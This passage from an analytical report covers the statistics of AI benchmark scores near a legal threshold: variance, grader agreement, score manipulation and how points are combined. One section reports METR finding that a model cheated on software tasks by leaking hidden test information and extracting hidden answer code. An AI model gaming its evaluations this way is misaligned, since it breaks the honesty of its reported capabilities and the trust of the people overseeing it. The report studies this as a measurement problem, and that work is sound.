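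The simple formula mixes two kinds of variation. Some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may also answer the same question differently each time. When testers run each of *n* questions *K* times and average the results, the variance of the final score is

(Var(question means) + average run variance / K) / n

and the standard error is its square root. A *question mean* is the model's average result on one question over many runs, and Var(question means) is the variance of these averages across questions. The *average run variance* is the variance of the model's results on a single question, averaged over all the questions. Only this second quantity is divided by K. When K is 1 and answers are simply right or wrong, the two add up to p(1 − p), which gives the simple formula again.

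*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows why it matters to separate variation between runs from variation between questions. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. Repeated runs would therefore reduce the standard error of the fallacy score more than that of the table score.

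The Swedish data allow a rough estimate of the split. With one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run. The runs varied less than that because the tasks were the same each time. The square of 1.5 is about half the square of 2.1, so about half of the total variance came from the runs and the other half from the tasks.

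Two runs are enough for a crude estimate of the standard error. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task, two independent attempts will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the run variance. The average run variance is therefore half the share of tasks whose result changes between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, two identical runs of a model called M2.7 gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%. This implies a run variance of about 0.058 per task and a standard error of about 0.8 points for the overall score. The real error was probably larger, because results within a project tended to change together. In the worst case, a project's pass rate fell from 30% to 0%.

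A single run cannot separate the two kinds of variation, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes. That study ran everything three times.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. At temperature 0, ignoring rounding effects, it always gets a question right if that chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. This eliminates run variance but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the bugs at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

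### Whether the law names questions or an ability

A model's true score and the error around it both depend on the specification. If the specification lists the exact questions, every administration uses the same ones, so only run variance contributes to the error. If the specification describes an ability and the questions are a sample of it, another 200 questions could have given a different score. The error then also includes question variance, which repeating the runs does not remove.

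*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the fixed list to a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. A learner has to know those questions, and nobody needs to estimate performance on others. Wang argues that on most AI tests people care about the underlying ability, so the standard error has to include question variance. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider pool of similar questions "generalized accuracy". On a set of difficult science questions, it found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

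The table shows the effect on the 200-question component, assuming that half of the variance at 85% comes from the runs and half from the questions.

| Runs of each question | Standard error if the law names these questions | Standard error if the questions stand for a wider ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

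If the score is meant to cover only a fixed list of questions, enough repeated runs will settle almost any close case. But if the questions are a sample used to measure a wider ability, more runs cannot bring the standard error below about 1.8 points, and only more questions will reduce it further. Testers can accidentally hide this limit by treating ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 separate questions. The simple formula would then give a standard error of 0.8 points, when the correct figure for the wider ability is 1.9.

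The invented statute could be read either way. It sets its threshold as a score, and many components of that score are existing tests with fixed questions, which favours the narrow reading. But the score is supposed to measure how a model's abilities compare with an educated adult's, and a legislature would presumably care about those abilities. A developer whose model measured 81 would argue for the broad reading, because a wider band is more likely to reach below 80, while the authority would prefer the narrow one. The drafters should specify which reading applies.

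The serious weakness of a fixed list is that a developer can train a model on the questions once they are known. The sampling approach also has a weakness, because Miller's formulas assume that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger population, which he describes as hypothetical and unseen. People who write benchmarks rarely choose questions this way, and if they favoured one style of problem, the standard error will not include the resulting bias. An authority could avoid both problems by keeping a large, secret bank of questions and drawing 200 at random for each test. The statute could then define the ability as performance on the whole bank, and the questions would actually be drawn at random, as the formula assumes.

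Comparing a model's score with a legal threshold also leaves more question variance than comparing two similar models does. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the question variance cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wang finds that run variance is usually the larger part of what remains, and averaging over repeated runs can reduce it. A fixed threshold such as 85% has no results on individual questions, so none of the question variance cancels. A statute could instead require a model to match a named reference model on the same questions, but someone would then have to keep the reference model running for as long as the law was in force.

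### Correcting for related questions

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, but many tests include several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong, so four such questions can provide little more information than one.

Miller's correction adds a term to the squared standard error:

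(1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores on two different questions in the same group, s̄ is the model's average score on the whole test, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If the model tends to do well on some groups and badly on others, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

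Suppose the 200 questions are about 50 passages, with four questions on each. If the results within a passage have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 2.5 points to 4.0. If the model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the test is equivalent to one with 50 independent questions, and the standard error is 5.0 points.

The correction can be just as large on real tests. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On another reading test it barely changed. The AGI Score also tests reading comprehension, so a regulator would need to check for groups of related questions before trusting the plain formula.

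If the law names the questions, the choice of passages no longer matters, but scores on different questions can still be correlated within a run. Busy servers, which probably caused the time-of-day swings at Anthropic, could lower the scores on many questions at once, so testers should spread their runs over several days. They should also calculate the run error from the total scores of whole runs, because a calculation that treats the questions as independent would miss this correlation.

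### Small samples and hierarchical models

The simple formula is unreliable when there are few tasks. A model that solves ten tasks out of ten gets a standard error of zero, even though it may still fail at times. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute propose a method for such cases in *HiBayES*. They also consider thresholds like those used in law, asking whether a model that scores 24.9% on a test is harmless and one that scores 25.1% is risky if concern begins at 25%.

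HiBayES is a software package for hierarchical Bayesian models. A hierarchical model follows the structure of the test, in which attempts belong to questions, questions to subjects, and subjects to broader domains. In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a stated assumption about plausible scores, called a prior, and updates it with the results. The software estimates all the levels together and gives a range for each. Under the model's assumptions, a 95% range has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

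Because the levels are linked, results in one area influence the estimates in another. This is called *partial pooling*, and it has the most influence on components with few tasks. Suppose a model solves nine of ten tasks on one component and about 70% on similar components. If the related results carry as much weight as ten extra tasks, the estimate for the component falls from 90% to (9 + 7) / 20, or 80%. If the model had solved 180 of 200 tasks, the same related results would lower the estimate only to 89%.

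This makes statistical sense, but it could be hard to defend in a legal dispute. A developer whose model solved nine out of ten tasks, when the cut score was 85%, would learn that the model had failed partly because of its results on other tests. The developer could also challenge the prior. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated assumption is at least open to criticism. That is true, but the authority would still have to fix both the prior and the pooling rule before it saw any results.

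Some evidence supports the approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares it with the cluster bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples groups of results. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The study distributes its models through the HiBayES package, so it is not an independent test. NIST also reports that a related kind of model gives narrower bands than simple averages do, though the model requires more assumptions about the data.

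Miller's formulas are probably good enough for a component with several hundred questions, and a judge could follow them. Hierarchical models are more useful for agentic components with ten or twenty tasks, where the simpler formulas can be badly wrong.

### What repetition costs

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens in their experiments, or roughly 213 million for each pass through the 500 tasks. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a single task on some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. ARC Prize's Standard test of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, so ten such runs would cost $260,000 for one benchmark.

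The number of runs needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. This assumes their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing one model with a fixed threshold takes about half as many runs of that model, because only the model's score is uncertain. These figures account only for variance between runs, so they apply to a law that specifies its test questions.

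If the law is about an ability wider than performance on these particular questions, new questions are a better use of money than repeated runs. Suppose the authority can pay for 1,000 answers on the component with the 85% cut score. Running 200 questions five times gives a standard error of 2.0 points, while running 1,000 different questions once gives 1.1. If the extra questions don't already exist, writing good ones is expensive. The authority should also repeat a few hundred of the questions to measure the run variance.

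Some tests don't need repeated runs. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without first writing out any reasoning, testers can use the probability it assigns to the correct answer as its score. Miller notes that this removes the run variance entirely. The method doesn't work for tasks that need reasoning or tools, which take the most compute to repeat.

Testers can also save money by stopping early. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding runs only until the uncertainty band narrows to a preset width. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests its stopping rules by using hierarchical models to check whether shortened versions of 2,000-trial runs lead to the same conclusions as the full runs.

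A legal test could safely use a stopping rule based on the width of the band, because the width gives little indication of which side of the line the model is on. But the test should not let testers stop as soon as the score crosses the line. If a model's true score is exactly on the line, its running average has an 82% chance of being above the line at some point in ten runs, so a tester allowed to stop then would usually get the result they wanted.

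## Grading open-ended answers when the result is close

Repeated runs reduce chance error, but someone still has to decide whether an essay is good enough or a synthetic voice sounds natural. The AGI Score is a list of tasks, and anyone can check by hand whether a model can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it is "not an automatic evaluation nor a dataset", and they accept that "different people could issue their own estimates of the AGI score". They leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable.

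*Scorer discretion* is graders' freedom to award or withhold points when the rules do not settle the answer. It is sensible for a research paper, where little depends on the exact total. Under the invented statute, however, two reasonable graders could put the same model on opposite sides of the legal threshold.

### Which points depend on judgment

Four components depend mainly on a grader's opinion.

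| Component | Points | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 | Whether the model's essays deserve at least 4 out of 6 on the scale of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test |
| Voice | 3 | Whether speech sounds natural (2 points) and conversation flows without long delays or too many interruptions (1 point) |
| Image and video generation | 3 | Whether the model is proficient at simple images, complicated images and short videos (1 point each) |
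| Fluency | 6 | Whether the model produces ideas, phrasings, solutions, words, names and sketches as well as a typical educated adult (1 point each) |

GPT-5 earned 11 of these 15 points. The paper gives no test for voice, only sample sentences for the model to say. Grading fluency also takes judgment, even though it involves counting. One task is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, and the grader has to decide whether stirring coffee and stirring paint are one use or two. Originality counts as well as quantity. The paper also gives no figure for the typical adult, so a grader would have to test some people or guess.

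Another 16 points depend on judgment less obviously, because reaching a set mark on a known test earns them only "subject to memorization and robustness checks". The clause covers 19 points in all, including the three for writing, and applies to most of the mathematics and nearly all the science and history. The checks are meant to catch models that have seen the questions in training. The paper suggests rewording the questions or asking similar new ones, but does not specify how large a drop in score is too large. If a model scored 96% on the published arithmetic problems, where the mark is 95%, but 93% on reworded versions, the grader would have to decide whether it keeps the two points.

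Graders have some choice in awarding 31 of the 100 points, and even the remaining tests aren't entirely mechanical. The paper says that a model "must exceed" some marks, while passing others "suggests proficiency". It usually treats a pass on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

The scoring rule can magnify the effect of a single verdict. In visual perception, a model gets 2 points if it is proficient at at least one of five tasks and 4 points if it is proficient at all five. A model that is clearly proficient at four therefore scores 2 or 4 depending on the fifth, which might be whether its image captions read like a person's.

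### How to measure agreement between graders

Suppose two graders each mark the same ten essays from 1 to 6, and 4 is a pass.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Grader B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of essays on which the graders reach the same verdict, pass or fail. They agree on eight of the ten essays, or 80%.

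Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each grader passes seven essays, so if they handed out passes at random they would both pass an essay 49% of the time and both fail it 9% of the time, for a chance agreement of 58%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas, depending on how often the graders would agree by chance. If each grader passed 90% of the essays, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a raw agreement of 80% would be slightly worse than chance.

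Kappa in this form uses only the pass or fail. The *intraclass correlation* uses the marks themselves, and is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between essays:

variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between graders)

The two variances here are about 0.57 and 0.25, which gives a correlation of about 0.7. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so a single grader's mark typically differs by half a point from the average mark many graders would give.

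The graders' disagreement could change a model's total score by three points, though none of these figures shows this. The paper doesn't say whether a model needs an average of 4 or a mark of 4 on every essay. If it needs an average of 4, it earns the three writing points from grader B, whose marks average 4.0, but not from grader A, whose marks average 3.9. A model with 77 points from everything else would then score 80 with grader B and 77 with grader A.

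Marking more essays would average out random disagreements between graders, but it would not remove the gap that arises when one grader is always slightly harsher than another. Because the legal threshold is a fixed score, the authority should use a version of the intraclass correlation that counts this gap as disagreement. Some versions measure only whether the graders put the essays in the same order.

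### How well experts and AI graders agree

For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an AI model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

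The researchers fairly describe the AI grader's agreement rate as only 5 percentage points below the experts', but the experts' own rate is low. If each comparison had just two equally likely verdicts, coin tosses would agree half the time, and kappa would be about 0.42 for the experts and 0.32 for the AI grader.

The gap between expert and AI graders also widens when a panel of experts replaces a single one. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and graders make independent mistakes. Two experts who agree 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, and the AI grader about 75% of the time. A majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Running the AI grader three times would help much less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes each time. The 92% figure is optimistic, because real experts share some tastes and blind spots.

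An AI grader is attractive because expert grading takes so long. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples of each model's work on each task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take one person about a year. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

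Expert graders can be biased too. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style, which may have revealed which model wrote each one. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. An expert's opinion of one of these companies could have affected the grades. Claude Opus 4.1 still ranked above OpenAI's own models, so there is no obvious sign that graders favoured OpenAI, which ran the study.

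Presentation also affected the verdicts. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as stray black squares that appeared in more than half of its PDFs. After OpenAI prompted the model to check its layouts, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Formatting is part of the quality of a client's report but may not be relevant to a statute about cognitive ability, so graders would need instructions on whether to count it.

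AI graders tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first, and writing that resembles their own. Showing each pair of answers in both orders deals with the order bias. The other two biases are harder to remove, and a developer could train a model to exploit them.

### One model with three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. The way METR counted that cheating mattered more than anything it could learn from repeated runs of the model.

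METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
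| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None published |

All three estimates come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. As with the choice of configuration, more runs would narrow the range in each row but would not make the three estimates agree.

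Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure rewards only work done as instructed, but the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success recognises that breaking into a hidden test is itself a skill, and a worrying one, although the task wasn't meant to measure it. Dropping the attempts avoids classing them as either, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

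METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. An evaluator can weigh evidence this way, but a statute that depends on a fixed number does not allow this.

The same problem could decide a component of the AGI Score. Suppose an item's cut score is 85%, and a model attempts 50 tasks, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 5 and failing 5. The model gets 80% and loses the points if testers count cheating as failure, but it earns them with 89% if testers drop those attempts, or 90% if they count cheating as success.

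It would be better to repair the environment and rerun the affected tasks, as METR recommended in its earlier guidelines for failures with a simple remedy. The specification would still need a rule for a model that cheats again. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so testers have to keep these fixed too.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

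The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose the key has the wrong answer for ten questions in the 200-question component from earlier, where a model needs 170 correct answers. A model that answers 167 of the other 190 questions correctly has a true rate of 88%, but if it also answers those ten correctly, it scores 167 out of 200 and fails.

Grading mistakes can also raise a model's score. If the grading program accepted any answer to the ten questions, a model with 160 correct answers on the sound questions would reach 170 and pass, although its true rate is just over 84%. Repeating the test would reproduce either error exactly.

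The obvious remedy, removing bad questions, creates more room for discretion. A developer that wants to stay under 80 has an incentive to look for flaws in the questions its model passed, and the authority may look harder at the questions the model failed. Even if every objection were correct, checking only the passed questions or only the failed ones would bias the score. Reviewers should check the questions before the test. If a fault is found afterwards, they should examine every question without knowing how the model answered it, then regrade all the affected models.

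Grading open-ended answers gets harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that once models can answer the easier questions, only the hardest ones distinguish between them. Few people can write such questions, and the right answer may be disputed. The paper's evidence is an economic model and data on expert labour from one company, micro1, rather than a count of faulty questions. If its argument is right, a close case will often depend on the questions that the fewest people can check.

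### What graders do when they know the pass mark

The graders discussed so far disagree honestly, but graders who know the pass mark and care about the result can also inflate scores. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) uses reforms to the grading of New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, to study how teachers inflated scores and what happened to the students.

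The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important pass marks at 55 and 65. They include essays and other open-ended questions, and for many years teachers at the student's own school graded them. Dee and colleagues had data on about 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

The researchers could not see which scores teachers had changed, so they fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from the pass marks and used it to predict how many students should have landed just below and just above each mark. Far fewer students than predicted scored just below a pass mark, and far more scored at or just above it. From the size of these differences, they estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the exams.

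Correcting mistakes does not easily explain the extra scores. The rules required a second grading of mathematics and science exams that scored between 60 and 64, but honest corrections would lower some scores and raise others well above the cutoff. In mathematics and science, where teachers could add single points, almost all the extra scores were at exactly 55 or 65. State tests for younger pupils, which the state graded centrally, had no similar excess.

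Formal incentives don't seem to explain the manipulation. It was already common before New York began judging schools by these results, and schools where an experiment tied teachers' bonuses to the scores inflated slightly fewer of them than comparison schools did. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice also seems to have depended on particular groups of teachers, since it persisted in a school's department when the staff stayed and mostly disappeared when they left.

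Newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011. The state banned regrading near misses that May and then moved towards having teachers from other schools grade the exams at central locations. About half the city's high schools tried central grading in June 2012, and every high school in the city had adopted it by June 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated.

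| June exams | Grading rules | Schools that tried central grading in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with regrading of near misses | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central grading only in the schools that tried it | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban on regrading came with a lot of bad publicity, which may have caused some of the first drop. The second drop is more clearly due to central grading, because the figures for the other schools barely changed that year. Nobody knows whether central grading would have been enough without the earlier ban.

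The regrading rule would have biased scores upward even with honest graders, because only near misses get a second chance. The earlier model, with a true score of 78, measures 80 or more about one time in six. If all its error comes from grading, and the authority independently regrades every score from 75 to just under 80 and keeps the higher result, the chance of a final score of 80 or more rises to 28%.

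As with the Regents exams, graders of AI tests would know the threshold, have discretion over open-ended answers and perhaps know whose work they were marking. Small judgments would also change the final score by several points. On the English exam, one extra essay point typically added four points to the final score, and one verdict on writing can add three points to an AGI Score.

Graders applying a statute would have different motives from the graders in New York. Passing helped the students, whereas crossing 80 would impose duties on a developer, so a developer's own graders would be tempted to mark down. A regulator's graders might lean either way, depending on whether they feared missing a dangerous model or losing a lawsuit. The size of the New York effect therefore can't be used to predict what would happen under a statute. The New York case shows only that conscientious professionals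 can distort scores near a cutoff even when they aren't paid to.

Manipulation would also be much harder to detect. Dee and colleagues needed a great many exams to see the bulge at the pass mark. An authority might test only a dozen models in a year, too few for any statistical method to find a pattern in the scores. The authority would have to prevent manipulation, because it could not count on discovering it later.

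### Controls on grading

The easiest control is to write the grading rules before the test. They should define when two ideas count as one, how large a drop on reworded questions means a model loses its points, whether every essay must reach the mark or only the average, and what happens after cheating or a faulty question. An authority can draft these rules by having several people grade old answers and discuss the cases where they disagree.

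Graders should not know the running total. Someone who knows that a model has 77 points also knows how three more for writing would affect the legal result. The authority can give each component to different graders and seal the scores until all are in. It can also mix the model's answers with those of other models and of people, although experience with GDPval suggests that some graders will recognise a model's style. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style would hide the author but remove much of what a writing test is meant to grade.

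Double grading means that two people mark every answer without seeing each other's marks. With the figures from the ten essays, averaging two graders cuts the typical error on one essay from 0.5 to about 0.35 of a point, but it does little when both graders want the student to pass. The Regents exams already had two independent graders for each essay, and in mathematics and science different teachers regraded the open-ended questions on exams that had narrowly failed. Scores were still inflated because all the graders worked at the same school and knew where the pass mark was.

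Adjudication means settling a difference between two graders. The Regents rule for essays, which were marked from 1 to 4, is a reasonable model. If the two marks were one point apart, the student got the average. If they were further apart, a third grader marked the essay, and the final mark was the one that two graders shared or, if all three differed, the middle one. The student's total played no part in deciding whether a third grader was needed. An authority should follow the same principle and never reopen grades just because the total is close to 80.

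An AI grader could help by marking every answer and flagging those where it differs sharply from the human graders. If it flags answers throughout the test, it adds a check without favouring a result on either side of the threshold. The human graders would still decide the marks. Letting the AI decide alone would save a great deal of money, but it would apply the same bias to every answer.

Finally, the authority can publish the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model did, with the marks and the graders' reasons. A developer could then dispute a particular mark instead of the total. But published questions soon end up in training data. Esposito and Zhang favour publishing a benchmark's procedures, which they argue makes it more valid, and keeping a protected pool of live questions, because publishing those makes it less valid. An authority could therefore publish its rules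 at once and the transcripts after it has retired the questions. In the meantime, it could show the full record to the developer's representatives in confidence.

These controls work best when the graders have no stake in the result, so they also depend on who appoints them.

### Why some judgment should remain

A legislature could try to avoid these problems by removing every component that needs human judgment. The remaining score would be easier to defend in court, but it would leave out essays, speech and much of what people mean by general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues defend their open-ended tasks by arguing that automatic tests usually fail to cover the ability they are meant to measure. They also expect a list of tasks to last longer than any fixed dataset.

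A detailed rubric has a similar weakness. If it awards a point for a clear thesis and another for three supporting examples, a developer can train a model to include both in an essay that is still poor. An excellent but unusual essay may lose marks because nobody anticipated it when writing the rubric. In GDPval, experts also considered structure, style and relevance, which matter to professional clients but are hard to reduce to a checklist.

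Fixed rules can also fail when something unexpected happens. Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a rule for handling cheating, which gave a figure of 11.3 hours. METR then judged that figure unreliable and explained why. An authority that applied the rule mechanically would have reported only the 11.3 hours. Its report would have been consistent and easy to audit, but it would have left out the most important fact about the test, which was that METR didn't consider the figure reliable.

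It makes sense to let blind graders judge individual answers, such as whether an essay is good, but to use fixed rules for questions that affect many answers at once, such as how to score cheating. For cases the rules didn't anticipate, the authority could allow a written exception, approved by people who don't know the total score. It should also report how many points depended on split verdicts. A score of 81 is less certain if graders disagreed on components worth four of those points than if they agreed on all of them.

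## Combining the component results into one score with a band

Once the graders have finished, the authority has to combine the component results into a single total and estimate the error in it.

### How test results become points

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities 10 points because they don't know which abilities matter most in an AI system. In people, skill at solving unfamiliar problems predicts performance on many other mental tasks, but that may not hold for AI. They also set cut scores for individual items within each ability.

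| Component | What the model must do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Exceed 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment | 2, with no partial credit |
| Writing | Get at least 4 out of 6 on GRE essays | 3 |
| Avoiding invented facts | Keep its hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions | 4 |
| Speech recognition | Match human error rates on clear recordings, then on noisy ones | 2 for each |
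| Finding patterns | Reach the 50th percentile of people on Raven's matrices (puzzles about patterns in a grid), then the 90th | 1 for each step, on both a verbal and a visual version |
| Visual reasoning | Exceed 80% on each of five tests | 2 |

Improving from 84.9% to 85.1% on PIQA earns a model two points if it also passes the moral judgment test, while improving from 60% to 84% earns none. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned all three writing points, so readers can't tell from the total which writes better.

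A component is fragile when the model has to pass every one of several tests. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the five visual reasoning tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 59% of the time. Allowing different ways to earn the points makes a component more stable. In science, a model earns both points if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. With an independent 90% chance in each subject, it would earn both points 97% of the time.

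### The mean and variance of the total

The total can be written as

S = Σ wᵢ · 1[Xᵢ passes its cut score]

where wᵢ is the number of points for component *i* and Xᵢ is the model's result on it. The term in brackets equals 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. A component with two steps, such as speech recognition, counts as two terms.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model passes component *i* in one administration. The model's true score is then

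Σ wᵢpᵢ

and the variance of the total is

Σ wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ(pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)

The second sum covers every pair of components, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of passing both. If the components are independent, pᵢⱼ equals pᵢpⱼ and the second sum is zero.

The probability that a model passes a component depends on how many standard errors separate its true result from the cut score. Suppose testers ask 1,000 factual questions, the cut score is 5% invented answers, and the model's true rate is 4.8%. The standard error is about 0.7 points, so the measured rate falls below 5% in roughly 60% of administrations. At a true rate of 3%, the model would almost always pass. Components that a model always passes or always fails add nothing to the variance of the total, so all of the error in the total comes from the borderline components.

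### A model with 74 secure points

Suppose a model tested under the invented statute is certain to earn 74 points and certain to miss 11. The other 15 points depend on eight borderline components.

| Borderline components | Chance of passing each | Average points | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worth 4 points | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.84 |
| One worth 3 points | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.89 |
| Two worth 2 points | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
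| Four worth 1 point | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 8.5 | 8.73 |

The model's true score is 74 + 8.5 = 82.5. If the components are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √8.73, or about 2.95. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of passes and failures gives an 83% chance of scoring at least 80 on a single test. About one test in six would therefore put the model below the threshold even though its true score is above it.

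Testers would see only the measured total. If it came out at 82, the 95% band would be

82 ± 1.96 × 2.95, or roughly 76 to 88.

If the model's average stayed at 82.5, six independent administrations would narrow the band to about 80.1 to 84.9, just clear of the line.

The component worth only 4 of the 100 points accounts for 44% of the variance in the total, so extra questions would be most useful there. Extra questions on a component that the model always passes would not reduce that variance.

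Nobody knows the probabilities in the table, so testers have to estimate the error from the results. They can repeat the whole battery and measure how much the totals vary. Resampling the existing results with a bootstrap takes less work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a three-level bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. For the AGI Score, a program could resample the questions in each component, apply the cut scores and add up the points, then repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals would give an approximate band. The band would be least reliable when components score very close to their cut scores, because the bootstrap gives a model that lands exactly on a cut score about a 50% chance of passing, even if it got that close by luck.

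The specification also has to state whether testers average before or after they apply the cut scores. Suppose a model has 77 secure points and one 4-point component that it passes 60% of the time. If testers score each administration separately and average the totals, the average approaches 77 + 2.4 = 79.4. If they average the component's results first and apply the cut score once, the model will almost certainly pass the component after enough runs, because its true result is above the mark, and its total will be 81. The two procedures can therefore put the same answers on different sides of the threshold. The first matches the definition of the true score as an average over administrations, but a statute could reasonably use either.

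### When components rise and fall together

The standard deviation of 2.95 assumes that each component passes or fails independently. But a single scaffold or grader can affect many components at once, so gains on one are less likely to cancel losses on another.

Suppose the same grader marks all eight borderline components and is equally likely to be lenient or strict. A lenient grader raises each component's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and a strict one lowers it by the same amount. The average total is 85.5 with a lenient grader and 79.5 with a strict one. The overall average is still 82.5, but the standard deviation across both kinds of grader rises to about 4.0.

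The upper bound comes from assuming that every pair of components is perfectly correlated. The standard deviations of the components then simply add up:

Σ wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ≈ 7.3

The standard deviation can't quite reach this bound, because a component the model passes 70% of the time can't always have the same result as one it passes 50% of the time. The highest possible standard deviation is about 6.8, which occurs if the model scores 89 in 50% of its administrations, 81 in 10%, 77 in 10%, and 74 in 30%.

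| How the eight components are related | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.95 | 83% |
| One lenient or strict grader for all eight | 4.0 | 73% |
| As closely tied as possible | 6.8 | 60% |

Repeated runs reveal this extra error only if the shared cause changes between them. Ten administrations with the strict grader would average about 79.5, with a standard error of only 0.9. Ten with the lenient grader would average about 85.5, with an even smaller standard error. Neither set alone would show that switching graders could change the average by 6 points.

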